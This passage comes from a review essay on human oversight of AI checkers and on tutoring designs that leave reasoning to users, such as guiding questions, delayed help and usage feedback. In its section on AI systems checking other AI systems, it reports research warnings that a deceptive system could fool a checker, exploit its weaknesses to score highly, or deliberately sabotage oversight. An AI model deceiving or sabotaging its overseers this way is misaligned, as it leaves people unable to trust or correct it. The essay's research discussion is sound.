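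DeepMind's checker was right 87.7% of the time, so to keep accuracy the same, a person reviewing all its verdicts would have to correct its wrong answers at about seven times the rate at which they overturned its right ones. A reviewer who overturned 10% of the right answers would have to correct 71% of the wrong ones. If the checker were right 99% of the time, a reviewer who overturned more than about 1% of its right answers would lower accuracy even if they corrected every error. On the sentences where the checker was unsure, it was only 60.5% accurate, so the rate of correcting errors would need to be only about one and a half times the rate of overturning right answers, which is why it helped to send people only those sentences.

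So the objection is right about average accuracy, but that measure weights every mistake equally. An overseer who always defers would miss even the most harmful errors, such as an agent deleting all of a company's records after making 99 useful changes to them. If missing an error does 100 times as much harm as blocking a correct action, and the system is right 99% of the time, an overseer would be worth having even if their objections were only slightly better than random, leaving aside their wages and the delay.

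People also need independent judgement to find out whether the AI judges better than they do. Jain and colleagues could measure that their checker was right 87.7% of the time only because trained people had already examined every sentence. The researchers expect such measurements to become harder as AI systems overtake experts, because fewer people will be able to provide the answers used as the standard.

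The earlier success of combining people with AI may also be a poor predictor of future results. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a chatbot outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found signs that people had answered the factual questions themselves when they already knew the answer and had otherwise accepted the chatbot's. This raises accuracy without anyone finding a flaw in the chatbot's reasoning, and it helps less as models can answer more of the questions that people can.

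### AI systems that check other AI systems

People may not need to catch the errors if another AI system can. AI checkers are cheap, they don't get tired, and they were more accurate than people on most of DeepMind's sentences. It would then matter less if human overseers had lost some skill or never had much.

Xu and colleagues warn that an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the system it checks, and that a deceptive system may be able to fool it. A system in training may learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses and earn high scores without doing what its developers wanted. Jain and colleagues add that a capable enough checker might deliberately sabotage the process, and that AI systems cannot determine what people value without asking them. These are mostly arguments about what could go wrong, and how often it does remains largely unmeasured here.

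People also have blind spots. In Xu and colleagues' main comparison, the human majority vote was right on fewer than a third of the questions that the AI got wrong. But a person can be useful without being a better judge than the AI, as long as they make different mistakes and someone can tell when to listen to them. In the deception tests, people were better at noticing signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine technical work.

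People using AI checkers would therefore still need judgement, but mostly about different things. They would examine fewer individual answers and instead decide whether the checker was reliable, which cases it should pass to a person, and what to do when its verdict conflicted with the answer it was checking. If they accepted the checker's own assessment of its reliability, they would be relying on it just as a rater does when accepting its verdict on a sentence.

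## Trials of designs that leave the reasoning to the user

People tend to rely on whatever an assistant gives them, so designers have tried making assistants give less help or give it later. They have also tried leaving the help available and changing what people ask for.

For the problem (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, an assistant could explain the method (subtract over a common denominator, then multiply), give the intermediate result, 3/8, which leaves only the multiplication, or give the answer, 5/16. With a design that changes the reply, the assistant might explain only the method. With one that changes the timing, it would give the answer only after the person has tried. With one that targets the decision to ask, it would give the answer on request, but the design would aim to make such requests rarer.

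Researchers have mostly tested these designs on problems like this one, where the assistant already has the right answer, so the evidence is mainly about assistants that give answers. Two studies of writing come closer to testing elaboration, because their participants were developing their own arguments.

### Replying with questions

In an early test in 2023, Valdemar Danry and colleagues showed 204 people statements on divisive subjects and asked whether the reasoning was valid. Some also saw an AI system's explanation of the reasoning's strengths or flaws, and others saw the same point as a question. In the checkout case, the explanation might be that timing alone doesn't show what caused the fall in sales, and the question might be "If sales fall after a change, must the change have caused the fall?" People recognised flawed reasoning more accurately with the questions. But the system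 was always right, and people could see its questions as they judged, so the experiment measured how well they judged reasoning with the system's help.

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested what people learn from such questions. They recruited 400 American adults who could not yet turn a description of a fence into an equation. In one practice problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard and leaves a 10-foot gap for a gate, so the equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. People attempted three problems, and after each attempt they received one of four kinds of feedback:

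- the correct equation
- the correct equation with a general explanation and a diagram
- the same, plus an AI-written account of any mistake they had made
- a conversation with an AI tutor that withheld the equation and asked questions leading towards it.

People who talked with the tutor corrected 64% of their errors during the conversation. On test questions that matched the practice problems, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who had read either kind of explanation. The gain did not extend beyond the skills they had practised.

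The questions helped people learn more, and people found the session more interesting and less frustrating with the tutor, even though it took nearly twice as long. Asher and colleagues had predicted that the questions would add no learning and would make the session feel more burdensome.

The extra time makes the learning result harder to interpret, because people who read explanations might have caught up if they had spent the same time on more problems. This is less of a problem when comparing the explanations with each other, and that comparison counts against assistants that explain at length. People who read about their own mistake did no better than those who read only the general explanation, and neither group reliably beat people who just saw the correct equation. This much larger experiment therefore doesn't support the suggestion, from a handful of VanLehn and colleagues' physics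 students, that explaining a person's own mistake helps.

Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Writing*, tested MAIKE, a chatbot that questions students about their own arguments. It looks for weak points in a student's essay and picks a question about one of them. It discusses the question with the student in a "Think" mode, then moves to a "Write" mode in which the student plans a change to the essay. It is supposed to supply no arguments or wording. Of the 65 secondary-school students in the study, some used MAIKE and others used a more general educational chatbot with the same language model and the same two modes.

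About 40% of the students improved their essay scores. MAIKE's users engaged more in discussion of ideas (56% against 44%), and students who used an idea from the discussion in a revision tended to improve more. That last result is a correlation, and better students may be more willing to revise. The study is unusual in recording whether students acted on the questions. Favero and colleagues cite logs from more than 14,000 students, about half of whom revised nothing after receiving AI feedback.

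### Having users explain their answers

An assistant can also ask for the user's reasons and comment on them. In *Practice Less, Explain More*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 92 adults learning introductory calculus. One group only solved problems. A second group also chose the reason for each answer from three options. The third group had to write the reason, and a language model marked it red, yellow or green and commented on what was missing. If a learner failed twice, the model provided a good explanation to refer to.

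Everyone practised for an hour. The people who wrote explanations finished about 17 problems on average, while those who only solved problems finished 59. The two groups then scored almost the same on the final test (85.2% and 84.6%). The menu group scored 81.3%, which was not reliably different.

Explaining did seem to help with one kind of question, where the correct response was "not enough information" because a necessary fact was missing, such as the slope of a graph on one side of a point. On these questions, people who had practised writing explanations scored 11.9 percentage points higher on their explanations than people who had only solved problems (p = 0.03). They were not reliably better at choosing the correct response.

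The shop owner makes this kind of mistake, drawing a conclusion from too little information. But the result deserves limited weight. It is one of several outcomes that Chen and colleagues measured. A language model also graded the test explanations on the same scale that had determined the colors during practice, so one group had spent an hour learning which explanations scored well. Finally, 104 of the 196 people who passed the initial screening dropped out, though at similar rates in each group.

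### Study modes in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

ChatGPT's study mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's learning mode all favor guiding questions. Study mode launched in July 2025 as a set of custom instructions for ChatGPT's existing model. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* warned that this could lead to inconsistent behavior and mistakes. In dozens of informal test conversations described in *TeachLM* (2025), the 2025 versions of all three modes sometimes gave answers away, relied on multiple-choice questions, and failed to deal with a student's confusion.

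Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports Google's trial of its own Guided Learning mode with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes, chosen at random, used Guided Learning in about half of their lessons for eight weeks, and the others had ordinary lessons. Students in the Guided Learning classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test that an outside organisation wrote and administered, though the 95% confidence interval was wide (0.03 to 0.49). About 76% of Gemini's messages included a guiding question, and 2% gave a direct solution.

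Students who were already good at mathematics gained more. Google and Fab AI estimated that the benefit shrank by about 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation a student started below average, which would leave a fairly weak student with almost no gain.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a trial in which more than 300 college students prepared for two exams, using either study mode or search engines and videos with AI summaries switched off. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience, OpenAI could not detect a difference between the groups, and technical problems had reduced some students' study time.

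Neither trial included a group with the ordinary chatbot, so the gains could come from the questions or from having a capable AI model to consult at all. In Sierra Leone, they could also come from the lesson plan, in which teachers introduced each session, had students work in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. Google and Fab AI attribute the result to the whole approach.

Other trials of question-asking tutors have the same gap. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the learning platform Eedi, human tutors supervised an AI tutor in British mathematics lessons. Its pupils got the first question of the next unit right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for pupils with human tutors alone. The supervisors sometimes had to step in because the AI tutor kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning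 in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a benefit from assistants that lecturers set up for their own courses. Some withheld final answers, but others explained concepts on demand or answered questions about the syllabus.

Students may also seldom use the tutor they are given. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year trial by Oreopoulos and Low of Khanmigo, a tutor that responds with hints and questions, in 18 American middle schools. Nearly every student tried it, but students engaged with it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. The effect on test scores was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what students gain from the same company's practice exercises without generative AI. Asher and colleagues' own tutor started the conversation itself, which may partly explain why it did better.

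### Making the help wait

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing" on people making decisions with an AI system's advice. The term comes from medicine, where it means interrupting a doctor's quick judgement to make them think again. One design had people commit to a decision before they saw the advice, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. The 199 participants followed the system's wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw advice and an explanation straight away. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from the designs.

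Committing first isn't always enough, since Recchia and colleagues' freelancers did so and still became surer of an AI system's wrong answers.

Working alone for longer before using an assistant may help more. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhi and colleagues in which people who had a language model from the start tended to fix on the information and positions it gave them. People who began alone could show stronger critical thinking if they had enough time. A shop owner who wants sales to recover by the weekend may not have that time. What people do while they wait may also matter, since a period of reading alone didn't help Fischer and colleagues' students in Berlin.

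In Asher and colleagues' experiment, all four groups had to attempt each problem first. The experiment therefore shows that questions can work well after an attempt, but not that they worked because of the attempt.

### Making the assistant less convenient

Chen and Gero took the idea of an obstacle further by testing six deliberately awkward chatbots. They had 24 people write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on subjects such as nuclear power. Each person wrote one paragraph alone, one with an ordinary chatbot, and one with each of the six awkward ones. One rejected prompts of fewer than 20 words and limited its replies to half the length of the prompt. Another had the user draft a reply before it gave its own. Two blurred or covered the reply, and users had to hold down four keys or keep moving a slider to read it. The fifth gave one sentence at a time, and the last only asked questions.

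People felt more ownership of their paragraphs with each of the six awkward chatbots than with the ordinary one. They also worked harder and took longer. A paragraph took about three minutes with the ordinary chatbot and more than six minutes with the slowest awkward one. Surprisingly, people took longer on average with every awkward chatbot than with no chatbot.

After a break, people tried to reproduce what they had written. They scored 38% for the paragraph they had written with the ordinary chatbot, about 78% for the one they had written with the chatbot that only asked questions, and 88% for the one they had written alone. So someone who mainly wants to remember their own argument would probably do better to write it alone, which would also be quicker. Chen and Gero did not grade the paragraphs, so the chatbots may have improved them enough to justify the extra time.

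The chatbot that asked for a draft first came closest to elaborating users' reasoning, because it commented on the user's draft and then built on it. It was also the only one of the six chatbots that did not reliably improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest that people could still adopt the chatbot's finished prose after contributing an idea. If so, making a first attempt protects only the reasoning that people put into it. However, the trial tested memory and did not measure reasoning.

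### Telling people how they have used the assistant

In August 2026, Maier and colleagues gave 704 adults in Britain ten fraction problems to practise on, with the answers available, and then six to solve alone. All participants knew they would take the test without AI. The test problems used new numbers, so nobody could succeed by remembering an earlier answer.

One group practised without an assistant. The other four had one that explained the method by default and gave an intermediate result or the full answer only when asked. While writing its instructions, Maier and colleagues found that the model tended to give complete answers nobody had requested.

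Two of the four groups received feedback after each practice problem. A language model wrote a short note on how the person had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and one thing they might notice about their own understanding. A bar showed how much of the work the person had done, from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The notes could include the fact that someone had read the working rather than done it, but not praise, blame or advice to use the assistant less. Maier and colleagues wanted to see what people would choose, and worried that if the notes gave advice, the study would only measure whether people followed it.

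Two groups earned points for effort, and one of them also received the feedback. A correct answer was worth 10 points if the person had used no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the answer. The points had no cash value.

| Group | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the answer | Practice problems solved | Test problems solved alone |
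|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 146 | n/a | 68% | 65% |
| Assistant | 137 | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| Assistant with feedback | 144 | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| Assistant with points | 138 | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| Assistant with both | 139 | 10% | 78% | 64% |

The main analysis uses odds ratios to compare the two groups that received feedback with the two that had an assistant but no feedback. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and a ratio of 1 means no difference between groups. Feedback cut the odds of asking for an answer by about half (an odds ratio of 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (1.51). The effects look smaller in the table, where answer requests fell by about 5 percentage points and test scores rose by about 5.

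Both results narrowly passed the statistical tests that Maier and colleagues had chosen in advance. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in test scores runs from slightly below zero to nearly 11 points.

The reason the feedback worked, if it did, is also unclear. Over nine practice problems, a fall of 5 percentage points means that each person asked for about half an answer less on average. That seems too little extra practice to explain a rise of 5 points on the test. The notes may have made people pay more attention to the method, or chance may have exaggerated the gain. The feedback doesn't seem to have made people better judges of what they had learned, since those who received it were no better at predicting their own test scores.

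The feedback did seem to break a habit of asking for answers. About as many people asked for at least one answer with feedback as without it. But after asking for one answer, people without feedback asked for the next one too 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback.

Points had no detectable effect on answer requests (odds ratio 0.66) or test scores (0.76). They made people use the assistant less overall, and possibly ask for fewer explanations of the method, even though those took no points. People given only points also reported more mental effort than people given only feedback. Taking points for help seems to have discouraged people from using the assistant, but not to have shown them which help was useful.

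The feedback groups scored about the same on the test as the group with no assistant, roughly 66% against 65%, so feedback at best undid a loss from using the assistant. There may have been no loss, because people who had the assistant without feedback or points scored only 3 percentage points below those without an assistant, a difference that could easily be chance. The interval runs from 10 points worse to 5 points better, so the loss could also be as large as the one in Liu and colleagues' repaired fraction experiment.

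Perhaps the assistant limited the damage by tending not to give answers unless asked. Fewer than 40% of the people who had only the assistant ever asked it for an answer, whereas most of Liu and colleagues' participants used theirs mainly to get answers. A default like this is easy to implement, and users can still get the answer with one short message. Maier and colleagues did not compare it with an assistant that gives the answer straight away, which would be necessary to find out whether the default helps.

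The test came straight after a short practice session, so the experiment measured immediate learning rather than deskilling, despite the paper's title.

Teaching people how to use an assistant is another way to influence what they ask for. Contractor and Reyes report mixed results from experiments that tell students how to learn with AI. Training people in the reasoning itself may work better. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment with Bocconi University in which more than 1,000 students worked on a realistic assignment. Access to ChatGPT improved the quality and coherence of their work, while an exercise in causal reasoning had a separate effect, the "broader thinking" of the title. The shop owner needs causal reasoning most, though better work on one assignment doesn't show that students could reason better a month later.

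### What it costs to withhold help

The most obvious drawback of these designs is that they take longer. Asher and colleagues' tutor nearly doubled the length of the session, and people who had to write explanations got through less than a third as many calculus problems. The extra time may be worthwhile for students, but it gives someone who only wants the task done a reason to use a different assistant.

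Sometimes users have already done the thinking that a design is meant to leave to them. One of Chen and Gero's participants had settled on a position and wanted "information or things to back up my thoughts", but the chatbot kept asking questions. Other participants found the questions useful while they were still making up their minds. An assistant that responds the same way to both kinds of user will annoy one of them.

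Withholding answers may also be hardest on the people who most need help. Maier and colleagues cite research by Myung and colleagues in English-language writing classes suggesting that it can discourage weaker students and make them more dependent on the system. The smaller gains for weaker students in Sierra Leone are consistent with this, though those students may also have struggled with reading or with the device. In Maier and colleagues' own experiment, people with less confidence in their arithmetic asked for more answers. There was no clear evidence that feedback helped them less than others, but the experiment was too small to rule that out.

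No single amount of help is likely to suit everyone. In *KNOWSIM*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) simulated users with different levels of knowledge and found that one assistant taught beginners the most, while a different one served advanced users best.

People also get around restrictions. To reach the 20-word minimum, one of Chen and Gero's participants padded prompts with repeated letters, and another pasted in text the chatbot had written earlier. One of Maier and colleagues' participants, who would have lost points for requesting the answer, instead asked the assistant to simplify 140/378. The result, 10/27, was the answer to the problem, but the scoring system counted it as an intermediate result. People can also avoid the restrictions entirely if they have access to an unrestricted chatbot.

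There is good reason to accept Liu and colleagues' view that Socratic modes are only a partial remedy, because users have to choose such a mode and stay in it, and those most inclined to ask for answers are probably the least likely to do so. Feedback avoids some of this problem because it imposes no restriction for users to get around. They can still ignore it, though, and people who read a note carefully nine times in one paid session may stop noticing it after a month.

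### Comparing the designs

| Design | Evidence | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions after a mistake | People learned more than from explanations, on material like the practice problems (Asher and colleagues) | Nearly twice the time |
| Questions about the user's own essay | More discussion of ideas (Favero and colleagues) | Students may not act on the questions |
| Written explanations with AI feedback | Better explanations on one kind of question, but no better test scores (Chen and colleagues) | Far fewer problems practised |
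| Commercial study modes | Gains over ordinary lessons (Google and Fab AI) and in one of two subjects (OpenAI), with no ordinary chatbot for comparison | Possibly little benefit for weaker students, and easy to leave |
| Deciding or working alone first | Less over-reliance in 2021, with mixed results since | Users dislike it, and it needs time |
| Awkward chatbots | More ownership and mostly better recall (Chen and Gero) | Slower than writing alone, and people find workarounds |
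| Feedback on one's own AI use | Fewer answer requests and higher unaided scores, both by a narrow margin (Maier and colleagues) | A note to read after each problem |
| Points for effort | No detectable benefit (Maier and colleagues) | People used the assistant less, including perhaps for guidance |

Questions after a mistake and feedback on one's own AI use have the best support, because each improved what people could do alone in a fairly large randomised experiment. An assistant could combine them in the checkout case. It would first ask the owner what else might have caused the fall in sales and how that cause would show up in the shop's figures. If the owner could think only of a rival's price cut, the assistant could ask whether as many visitors reached the checkout page as before. If the owner still couldn't think of another cause, it would mention the advertising campaign, explain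 how visitor numbers could distinguish the two causes, and ask the owner to rewrite the argument. An owner in a hurry could ask for the completed argument at any point.

After a few such conversations, the assistant might point out that it had suggested the rival causes each time and the owner had looked up the figures. The owner could then decide whether to keep dividing the work that way.

The experiments tested these parts separately, and only on problems with known answers. In the checkout case, the assistant can detect that the owner has considered only one cause, but it may never have the figures needed to check whether that cause is right.
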